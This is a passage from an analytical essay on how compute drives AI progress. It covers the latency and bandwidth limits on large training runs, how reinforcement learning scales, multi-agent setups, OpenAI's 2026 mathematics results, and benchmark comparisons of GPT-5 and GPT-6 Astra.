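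Larger models can also reach the same performance in fewer steps and with less data, according to a finding by Kaplan and colleagues reproduced in 12 Grams of Carbon's *The Final "Ilya's Papers to Carmack" Paper*. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a model with 200 billion parameters would match the example model's loss after 3.8 trillion tokens instead of 10 trillion, which reduces the number of steps by a factor of 2.6 if the batch size stays the same. But training on less text also lowers the critical batch size, so if each model trains at its critical batch size, the number of steps falls by a factor of only about 1.6.

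Whether fewer steps save time depends on how well engineers can split the larger model across chips. Bergsma and colleagues calculate that large models trained on less text would finish soonest if the models could be split perfectly. If engineers can only split the batch, a small model trained on more text may be quicker, because the extra text allows a larger batch.

### Communication and the latency wall

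Chips that share a training run also have to exchange results. Engineers can divide the multiplications within a layer among several chips, or give different layers to different chips. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, modelled these methods together with data parallelism to estimate how large a three-month run could get.

Bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can move each second, is one of two things that slow a large cluster down. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add operations in the time it takes to read one byte from its memory, so it stays busy only if it gets large blocks of work. Dividing a run among more chips makes the blocks smaller, so the chips spend more time waiting and their utilisation, the share of peak speed they achieve, falls. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say it typically falls in inverse proportion to the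 cube root or fourth root of the number of chips. Ten times as many chips would then make the run only about five times as fast.

The other limit is latency, the delay before a result arrives. More cables can carry more data, but they don't shorten the delay. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for one multiplication and the exchange that follows, and their simplified model needs four of these per layer in each step. With the example model's 83 layers, each step has about 3 milliseconds of latency. If the formula of Zhang and colleagues held at this scale, the run could use a batch of about 30 million tokens and would need about 340,000 steps. It would then take at least 17 minutes because of latency alone, and limits on bandwidth and the number of chips would make it take much longer.

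Latency matters more in larger runs because they have more steps and more layers. With a thousand times the compute, a balanced run would use about 32 times as much text, which under the square-root rule means 5.6 times as many steps. Going by the models in the Chinchilla study, the model would also have about 2.5 times as many layers, so about 14 times as many operations would have to happen one after another.

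For three-month runs on H100s, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that utilisation starts to fall substantially at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. At about 2 × 10³¹ FLOP, a run can't finish within three months with any number of chips, a limit called the "latency wall". The research institute Epoch AI, which allowed runs of up to nine months, put this limit between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² FLOP.

The largest runs so far have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI put the largest at about 5 × 10²⁵ in 2024, so if they have kept growing fourfold a year, they are now near 10²⁷. At that rate, utilisation would fall once runs are 20 to 200 times larger, in two to four years, and runs would reach the latency wall in seven to nine years. A run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices, so money, power or the supply of chips may well stop growth before latency does.

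These figures come from theory and simulation and could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. They depend most on the batch size, because both limits rise with its square. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph usually assumed a batch of about 4 million tokens. A batch of 100 million tokens, which Khona and colleagues reached, would raise the limits 625-fold if frontier models could use batches that large equally well.

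The main estimate also depends on its assumption that batch size grows with the sixth root of compute. If batch size grew with the cube root, utilisation would stay high up to about 3 × 10³³ FLOP. The newer experiments imply a rate between the two, close to the fourth root.

Better hardware would also help, but a large gain would require both shorter delays and faster connections between chips. In the simulations, utilisation began to fall at 10²⁹ FLOP when all delays were cut tenfold, at 4 × 10²⁹ when Nvidia's fastest connections linked every chip, and at 5 × 10³¹ with both changes. The simulations leave out chip failures, which become more frequent as clusters grow. Larger runs can also need new software. According to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's chief system architect said the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 on exactly the same system as GPT-4.

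### Training across several sites

A company that can't get enough power in one place can spread a training run over several data centres. Google reportedly did this for Gemini Ultra, though the distance between the sites is unclear. Data parallelism suits this arrangement because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step.

Epoch AI considered a demanding case in which an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre connects data centres across the United States. Light takes about 55 milliseconds to travel around the loop, and the sites take about 110 milliseconds to synchronise. A 300-day run could still complete 240 million steps. With batches of 60 million tokens, that is enough for about 6 × 10³¹ FLOP of training.

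Bandwidth between the sites is a tighter limit. With a single network switch of the kind available in 2024, sending the gradients of a 16-trillion-parameter model would take about 5 seconds per step, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Epoch AI expected links between sites to become about 80 to 400 times faster by 2030, enough for 3 × 10²⁹ to 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Training across several sites allows a company to use more chips, but it also adds a delay to every step. For the example model, the same loop and switch would add about 0.14 seconds per step, or 13 hours in total, which is a small part of the 17-day run. If the company used ten times as many chips to finish in 1.7 days, the same 13 hours would lengthen the run by almost a third, unless the chips could do other work while they waited. Distant sites are therefore more useful for making a run larger than for finishing it sooner.

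### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

In pretraining, all the text exists before the run begins, but in reinforcement learning the model has to generate its own attempts at a task, one token at a time. More chips can run more attempts at once, but they do little to speed up any single attempt.

The critical batch size limits how many attempts are worth using in one update. McCandlish and colleagues expected this limit to be high for long tasks with rare rewards, because one attempt reveals little about which actions helped. OpenAI's Dota agents learned from tens of thousands of games running in parallel. But how long each update has to wait depends on the length of an attempt.

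Suppose a model needs 1,000 rounds of practice, and each round starts only after the model has learned from the last. At 100 tokens a second, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 100 seconds, and the 1,000 rounds take 28 hours. If an attempt is a million tokens, it takes nearly 3 hours, and the 1,000 rounds take 116 days, even with unlimited chips. If each attempt includes a month-long laboratory experiment, the model gets only 12 rounds a year.

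Developers can get around part of this limit. They can let rounds overlap, so the model learns from attempts by a slightly older version of itself, although those attempts become less relevant as the model changes. They can score attempts partway through, or train on short tasks and hope the skills carry over to long ones. Chips that generate each token faster would also shorten the time the model spends writing, but not the time it spends waiting for an experiment.

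This matters more for superintelligence than for today's models, because the standard for ASI involves projects that last about a year. No developer could let a model practise such a project from start to finish hundreds of times, so the model would have to learn the work mainly from shorter tasks.

### A shorter run or a larger one

More chips could still greatly shorten pretraining runs of today's size. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, the largest run that keeps utilisation high grows with the square of its duration. If the limit for a three-month run is 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could finish efficiently in about six days. It would need about 450,000 H100s, compared with 32,000 to finish in three months. Adding still more chips would save less and less time, and eventually none.

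The company would need millions of chips to finish a run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in three months, and doubling the number of chips would no longer halve the time. A run with a thousand times today's compute would be even larger, so it would probably take many months on similar hardware and with similar methods.

Companies have used their extra hardware for larger training runs. Notable runs also became about 20% longer each year from 2010, according to Epoch AI, while training compute grew. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model for 72 days on 16,000 chips. A laboratory with an AGI might prefer shorter runs so that it could test more ideas in a year, but it would give up some of the gains from scale.

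## Experiments with reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Developers can now add large amounts of compute after pretraining as well as during it. In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model trained with reinforcement learning (RL) to write out a long chain of reasoning before each answer. The announcement included two charts of scores on the AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. On one chart the score rose as OpenAI used more compute for RL, and on the other it rose as the model used more compute to answer.

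### How to read the o1 charts

The compute axis on both charts is logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off that axis, but the philosopher Toby Ord worked out in his October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?* that each chart covers a factor of about 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, and more RL training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%.

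The points lie close to a straight line, so each equal gain in score multiplies the compute required. On the inference chart, if a score of 20% costs $1 per question, 50% would cost $10 and 80% would cost $100.

In an earlier Forethought essay, *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), Ord pointed out that costs often rise this way when someone tries the same thing repeatedly. He compared o1 with an experiment in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best attempt. That experiment's curves were also nearly straight between about 20% and 80%.

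If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, 100 independent attempts give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A problem with a 0.01% chance needs 10,000 attempts for the same odds. When a test mixes problems of very different difficulty, each tenfold increase in attempts therefore lets the model solve roughly the same number of additional problems. So we can't tell from the straight line whether o1's reasoning works better than repeated guessing. Ord guesses that it does, and o1 had a harder task, because it had to choose one answer without being told which of its attempts was right.

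These charts also make it easy to mistake a more expensive model for a better one. On ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, o1 scored up to 32%, and its successor o3 reached 88% a few months later. But o3's most expensive setting used over 1,000 times as much compute as o1's cheapest. It cost about $3,000 per task, while an untrained person would do the same task for $3. Ord expected costs to fall about fourfold a year, which would make this performance affordable in around five years.

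About a year later, in December 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported that GPT-5.2 Pro had scored 90.5% at roughly $12 a task. Extra inference had given an early view of what cheaper models would soon do, but something else brought the cost down.

### What 10,000 times the RL compute bought

When OpenAI launched o3 in April 2025, it showed a longer version of the RL chart. In it, the AIME score rises from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

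The presenters did not explain what the axis measured. Epoch AI concluded that it almost certainly showed RL compute alone, because a model with a ten-thousandth of o3's total training compute would be unlikely to score 25% on the AIME. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much training compute as o1.

The first three orders of magnitude on the curve come from o1 and the last from o3, and OpenAI may have changed the training problems, the algorithm or the pretrained model in between. The curve is good evidence that RL kept working as compute grew, but weaker evidence about how much of the gain came from compute.

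Ord noticed that the RL line is half as steep as the inference line, so a gain that takes 100 times as much inference compute takes about 10,000 times as much RL compute. He found some support in comparisons between models. OpenAI's o1 needs about three times as many tokens to match o3, which fits the rule that ten times the RL compute is worth about three times the inference compute. On two other tests, o3 needs about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. This comparison can't confirm the rule because it fits only if GPT-5 had about ten times o3's RL compute, and OpenAI had not disclosed the figure.

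He then extended the calculation to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. By two earlier estimates, getting the same gain as one of those steps from inference would take about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, it would take 1,000,000 times as much RL compute.

At first, developers could still scale up RL without adding much to total training compute, because RL used so little of it. If pretraining uses 100 units of compute and RL uses 1, ten times as much RL raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. Once RL also uses 100, the same tenfold increase raises the total from 200 to 1,100, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from the company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached this point in July 2025. Ord did not think OpenAI, Google or Anthropic had quite reached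 it, but he expected only one more tenfold increase in RL that would add little to the total.

Epoch AI had made a similar forecast a few months earlier. It estimated that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model comparable to o1, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP for RL, or 20% of the compute used for pretraining. If developers kept multiplying RL compute by ten every few months, RL compute would catch up with total training compute within about a year. After that it could grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year. Genewein and colleagues reported in 2026 that the later stages of training had since begun to overtake pretraining, so the forecast was about right.

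The factor of a million is much less certain, because it is the product of several rough ratios and the slope for RL comes from one mathematics contest. In Ord's figures, RL needs three times as many orders of magnitude of extra compute as pretraining for the same gain. One critic guessed that the true ratio was between 1.5 and 2. If so, a gain that takes 100 times the pretraining compute would take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, a large but not absurd increase.

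The slope may be shallow partly because attempts get longer during training. R1's attempts grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over some 8,000 updates. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times as much compute allows only ten times as many updates. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of updates would then look half as steep when plotted against compute. Developers can limit the length of attempts, so this effect is not a fixed property of RL.

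### Whether training raises the ceiling

Ord's exchange rate between training and inference compute applies only while more of either still improves performance. Longer reasoning eventually stops helping, and critics replied that RL mainly helps by raising the score at which this happens. If a model's score levels off at 50%, longer reasoning will not bring it to 80%, so no amount of inference can match training that does.

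Ord largely accepts that RL makes longer reasoning useful. In one comparison, most of a reasoning model's improvement over its base model came from chains of thought about 30 times as long, and only a small part from better answers at the same length. But he concludes that progress that depends on ever longer reasoning gets expensive for users, because inference costs recur with every question. He doubts that most users would pay 100 times as much per question for somewhat better answers.

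His broader conclusion, that developers may have lost the ability to turn compute into more intelligence, went further than his argument supports, and he later said it had come across more strongly than he intended. Results since then favour the critics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes a test of 50 research-level problems that can take experts weeks. In 2025 Epoch AI tried the most compute-intensive settings of three leading models on 48 of them, and the best, GPT-5 Pro, solved 13%. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol model scored 83% on a revised version of the test in July 2026.

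Nobody has let GPT-5 Pro reason 10,000 times longer to see whether it could catch up. The revision also makes the scores only roughly comparable. Still, a jump of that size in under a year is hard to explain by newer models' longer reasoning alone.

### ScaleRL and S-shaped curves

When Epoch AI made its forecast, it knew of no rigorous scaling laws for RL like those for pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues from Meta and several universities published one in October 2025 in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. Their experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour).

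They trained models on problems with checkable answers and measured how often the models solved similar problems that they had held back. The results followed an S-shaped curve, slow at the start, steep in the middle and flat near the top:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R is the success rate after training with compute C, and R₀ is the success rate before RL. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute needed to get half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

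Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 1. It solves 40% of the problems at C_mid, 56% with ten times as much compute, and just under 60% with a hundred times as much. On a logarithmic axis, the middle of this curve looks much like the straight line in the o1 chart, and a developer who extended that line would overestimate the results of adding more compute.

Many technical choices, such as how to average the error over a batch, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its performance ceiling, but others changed the ceiling itself. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. No number of extra chips could have closed that gap for a developer using the less precise version. Larger models and longer permitted reasoning also raised the ceiling, but those changes take more compute. Some methods that did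 best in short runs had lower ceilings than the alternatives, so a company that picks its methods from small experiments can choose the wrong ones.

Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a method they called ScaleRL. They fitted a curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, then continued the run to 100,000 GPU-hours, and the results stayed close to the curve. This is a real test, but it only doubled the compute, whereas OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. No one has published a comparable prediction for RL. The held-back problems also resembled the training problems, so the curve does not show how well the skill carries over to other work.

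ScaleRL is evidence against the claim that compute alone is sufficient. Each combination of model and method had its own performance ceiling, and adding RL compute without changing either brought diminishing returns. ScaleRL better supports the weaker claim that compute is necessary, because good methods still needed long runs before their advantage appeared.

### Compute curves for the models of 2026

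Ord asked companies to show how their models perform over a range of inference compute, so that people could compare models at equal cost. OpenAI now does some of this. GPT-5.6's system card, OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks, gives curves across levels of reasoning effort instead of single scores.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-5.6 succeeded on 24.9% of tasks with a two-hour limit and 33.7% with a six-hour limit. The model was the same, so the 8.8-point gain came from the extra time. If the success rate rose linearly with the logarithm of the time limit, a limit ten times as long would add about 18 points.

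Extra reasoning added little on other tasks. Agents' Last Exam covers long professional tasks in 55 fields, and GPT-5.6 at medium effort scored only 1.7 points below its best result of 53.6. Either the gains from more reasoning have already leveled off there, or the tasks the model still fails need something that more reasoning doesn't provide.

Changing the model could matter more than letting it think longer. On ExploitBench, another test of attacks on software, GPT-5.6 scored 73.5% while its predecessor GPT-5.5 scored 47.9% with a comparable number of output tokens. Ord said that an improvement like this, at roughly equal inference measured in tokens, would be more impressive than a high score reached with any amount of inference. OpenAI also trained GPT-5.6 to finish tasks with fewer tokens, so newer models' gains do not always come from longer chains of thought.

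Smaller models can make up for some of their disadvantage in size by reasoning for longer. OpenAI reports that with more inference compute, the cheaper GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, often perform about as well as the older flagships GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Luna costs a fifth as much per token as Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model. Better training explains part of the smaller models' performance, but OpenAI has not said how much compute that training used. The results therefore measure the value of inference compute fairly well, but not the contribution of training compute.

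### Small errors and long tasks

Diminishing returns on a test can hide large gains in useful work. Sinha, Arun and colleagues made this argument in 2025 in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Suppose that a task has n steps, that a model gets each step right with probability p, and that a single error ruins the result. The chance of finishing is pⁿ, so the number of steps a model can complete with a chance of success s is:

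n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Reliability per step | Steps at a 50% chance of success | Steps at a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | about 1,050 |

Raising a model's accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to its score, which would look like a plateau on most charts, but the model can then finish tasks ten times as long. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the error rate, a thousandfold increase would let the model finish tasks eight times as long. These gains could continue after the single-step score had come close to 100%.

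To test execution separately from planning, Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan and the facts they needed and asked them to carry out many simple steps. Larger models carried out significantly more steps correctly, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. This supports the argument that short tests understate the benefits of scale.

However, the formula was too simple, because models became less accurate as a task went on. This was partly because mistakes in their earlier output made new ones more likely. Larger models had this problem too, but models trained to reason before each answer largely avoided it.

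The formula implies that superintelligence would require almost unattainable reliability. A project of 2,000 working hours with one critical step a minute has 120,000 steps, and an even chance of finishing it would require 99.9994% reliability per step. People finish such projects with far worse reliability because they notice and correct their mistakes, and an AI system would probably have to do the same.

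### More agents on one task

A company can also use inference compute to put several agents on a task at once. GPT-5.6 has a setting called ultra that coordinates four agents by default, and OpenAI published its scores beside those of a single agent:

| Test | One agent | Four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a computer's command line) | 88.8% | 91.9% |
| BrowseComp (finding obscure facts online) | 90.4% | 92.2% |
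| SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating flaws in complex software) | 71.2% | 74.3% |

The gains look small, but on Terminal-Bench the four agents failed on 28% fewer tasks. They also reached a given score sooner. But OpenAI says that ultra uses more tokens, so the table doesn't show whether coordination helped or one agent with the same total token budget would have done as well. In the experiment by Zarov and colleagues, most of the gain came from the extra tokens.

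In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Kim and colleagues at Google, MIT and elsewhere compared single agents with four kinds of team under matched compute budgets. They tested 180 configurations using three families of models. On financial analysis, which divides easily into separate questions, a team with a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent.

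The teams used some of their tokens on messages, which left fewer for the work. Agents that worked independently and unchecked amplified errors far more than teams whose coordinator reviewed the results. Using a team tended to improve results only a little, or to worsen them, when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks.

That last finding may already be out of date, since GPT-5.6's agents improved on single-agent scores of about 90%. But OpenAI did not hold the budget fixed, and newer models may be better at working together. The results for sequential work are likely to last longer, because Amdahl's law applies to any team of agents, however capable.

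### OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026

Contest scores and benchmarks describe progress on problems that people have already solved. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released new mathematical results that an unreleased model had produced. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a collection covering 372 open problems in geometry, computer science, algebra and other subjects, with full solutions to some and progress on others.

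TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. So the model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them. This number matters because earlier announcements lacked it. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* pointed out that when OpenAI released ten results in August, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had tried other major problems without success but did not say how many.

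A day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two relied on the same construction. These withdrawals don't show how many errors remain, since few people could have read hundreds of research papers by then.

Computer checking is a better safeguard. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which software can verify every step. The Xena Project, which promotes this kind of mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers had such code. This check catches sign errors, but people still have to confirm that the Lean statement means what the paper claims.

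Unless a proof is formal, even experts can take time to judge whether it is correct. In February, OpenAI (2026) published attempts at First Proof, a set of research problems whose solutions had been kept private. It considered at least five of its attempts likely to be correct, but lost confidence in another after the official commentary appeared. OpenAI also reported that the model, which was still in training, solved more of the problems as training went on. This is the closest thing to a training curve for research mathematics, though it covers only a handful of problems.

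In October, OpenAI gave an incomplete account of the compute behind its mathematics results. Its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most powerful subscription service. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The Navier–Stokes solution a few weeks earlier had taken 10,000 agents, each generating about 13 million tokens on average.

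The three-hour average covers only the successes. If the failed attempts took as long, the model spent 12,000 hours on the 4,000 problems, or about 32 hours for each problem on which it made progress. That is still far less than the time mathematicians had spent on the same problems. Hours also don't measure compute, because the FLOP ChatGPT Pro uses in an hour depends on the size of the model and how many lines of reasoning it follows at once.

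Longer thinking does not seem to explain most of the advance. In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high-school students get six problems over two days, according to Scientific American. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Willison said at the time that o1 had thought for seconds and this model for hours. Fifteen months later OpenAI's model still thought for hours, but it was working on open research problems. Unless each hour now involves far more computation, most of the improvement since the Olympiad must have come from how OpenAI built and trained the model.

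That still does not isolate training compute as the cause. OpenAI has not said how much compute it used to train the model or which methods it changed. A proper test would give the same 4,000 problems to versions of the model trained by the same method with different amounts of compute, and to the final version with different time limits.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, said that the public model Claude Fable had reproduced roughly half of OpenAI's ten August results within 24 hours, working alone and without internet access. This makes it less likely that the results depended on one secret method at OpenAI. The evidence is only suggestive, because both companies use broadly similar methods as well as enormous amounts of compute, and it helps to know in advance which problems an AI can solve.

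OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes in *An Alien Mind* that increasing computational power drives progress in machine intelligence and that new algorithms are largely "discoveries along the path of scaling". In his account, a company with more chips also tends to find better methods. He bases this view on OpenAI's experience since 2017 and on internal results that outsiders can't examine.

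Pachocki also writes that OpenAI could have made its models even better at mathematics but chose other priorities. This counts against the idea that the October results came from narrow training for mathematics. But he concedes that current algorithms improve easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Mathematics is among the easiest to measure, so the October results are weak evidence about fields such as management, where a good decision can take years to recognise.

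## What released models show about compute and better algorithms

Companies change almost everything between one released model and the next, so released models provide observational evidence, unlike controlled experiments that change one thing at a time. They are still worth studying because many are far larger than the models in published experiments and people use them for real work.

### A common scale for models

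Most benchmarks are informative for only a year or two before the best models get nearly everything right. Researchers can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took both tests and so link them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They gave each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and fitted this formula:

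score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D scores 50%. The slope α sets how quickly scores change on either side of that point. The model scores 88% if α(C − D) is 2 and 12% if it is −2. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, so it doesn't depend on assumptions about what causes progress.

Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a regularly updated scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the best score among models that did not reason before answering rose by about 6 points a year. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score among all models has risen by about 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI.

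That trend predicts about 165 points for early September 2026 and 168 for mid-November. GPT-6 Astra scored 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, scored 174, according to Epoch AI's newsletter *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November. Claude's score is about 6 points, or five months, ahead of the trend, and lies at the very edge of the range that Epoch AI gave a 90% chance of containing the next record. This could be the start of faster progress, but one or two models are not enough to establish it. When Ho and colleagues tested a method for detecting accelerations on artificial data, it detected one that wasn't there 38% of the time.

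A single number also leaves out differences between models. Another analysis of much the same data found that a second factor, which its author called "Claudiness", explained much of the remaining variation. Models high in Claudiness are good at coding and relatively poor at vision and mathematics. The benchmarks also lean towards subjects with clear answers. No point on the scale corresponds to AGI or superintelligence.

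### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model's pretraining run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, as in the earlier examples, that comes to between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who believes OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. GPT-4.5's ECI score of 137.6 was about 5 points below that of OpenAI's own o1, which came out two months earlier.

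But o1 had a training method that GPT-4.5 lacked. Among models that did not reason before answering, GPT-4.5 set a record, 2 points above the trend line and more than 11 points above the original GPT-4. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* proposes a fairer test, working out how much better than GPT-4 the new model should have been. OpenAI used to increase compute about 100-fold for each whole version number, so half a step means about tenfold. Two years of algorithmic progress at fourfold a year multiply that by 16, giving about 160 times the effective compute. Users in 2025 compared GPT-4.5 with its newest rivals, which already had most of that algorithmic progress, so they could see little more than the benefit of the tenfold increase in raw compute.

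GPT-5 followed in August 2025 and scored 150, about 12 points more than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI probably trained it with less compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to new reasoning methods, which could let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining compute. In a rough illustration, spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training would match the performance that the old methods reached with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training.

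OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't because it lacked the time, the training tasks and the spare compute for experiments, and was under pressure from competitors. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and that OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and do research.

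GPT-5 is good evidence that a better method can improve a model more than a several-fold increase in training compute. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most leading models used less than three times its training compute. One of them, o3, scored 21 points more than GPT-4. xAI spent an enormous amount training Grok 4, but it scored 146.9, about the same as o3.

However, the final training run is only part of the compute behind a model. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.5 does not, so some of the improvement came from inference compute. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development also rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. That includes the experiments that led to GPT-5, so OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

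### GPT-6 Astra

In the same article, Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it had learned to scale the new methods, and it did. According to Axios, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, came from its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips at its Stargate site in Texas. That may be no more chips than GPT-4.5 used, but the newer Nvidia chips at the site are about 2.5 times as fast as the H100. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, but if it lasted as long as GPT-4.5's, it used at least 2.5 to 6 times as much compute.

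Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, on nearly every test that the company published, but by very different amounts. These scores come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement:

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work in a command line) | 64.6% | 22.4% | 52.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (general command-line work) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
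| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% |
| LifeSciBench (life sciences) | 60.3% | 59.9% | not given |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert questions) | 57.2% | not given | 65.0% |

A larger pretraining run should help at least a little with almost everything. Astra improved only slightly on DeepSWE and LifeSciBench, despite plenty of room to improve, which suggests that its biggest gains came partly from training aimed at particular kinds of work. OpenAI credits major investments in pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment (training a model to do what its users intend), but doesn't say how much each contributed. It also used other models to supervise much of the training, which it had not done before on this scale.

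Even the size of the improvement depends on which version of a test is used. OpenAI's table uses an earlier version of an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, on which Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by only 0.3 points and trails Claude Fable 5.1 by 4.5. A few days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that on the newer version Astra scored 6 points higher than Sol and tied with Fable 5.1, at about 40% of the cost per task.

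A model's score on ARC-AGI-3 can depend heavily on its harness, the software that connects it to the test. The test consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own memory features.

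In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when changing two settings tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The choice of harness mattered more than how much reasoning Astra did per move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's memory features |
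|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The whole test also cost less at higher effort, presumably because a model that understands a game wastes fewer moves. A chart of score against total spending would therefore slope downward, and someone who read it as a scaling law would wrongly conclude that more compute makes models worse.

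Astra's 99.9% is a fair measure of the product, since customers can use the memory features, but the standard harness is better for comparing models. OpenAI's launch table puts that 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its footnote about the changed settings mentions only Astra. If Sol's score comes from the standard harness, the like-for-like rise is from 7.8% to Astra's 62.7% on that harness. That is still a very large rise, given that ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported only 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in spring 2026.

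On 96% of levels, Astra with the memory features needed fewer moves than the median person who finished the level. ARC Prize calls this a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI revised five of its published figures after the launch.

### Estimating the rate of algorithmic progress

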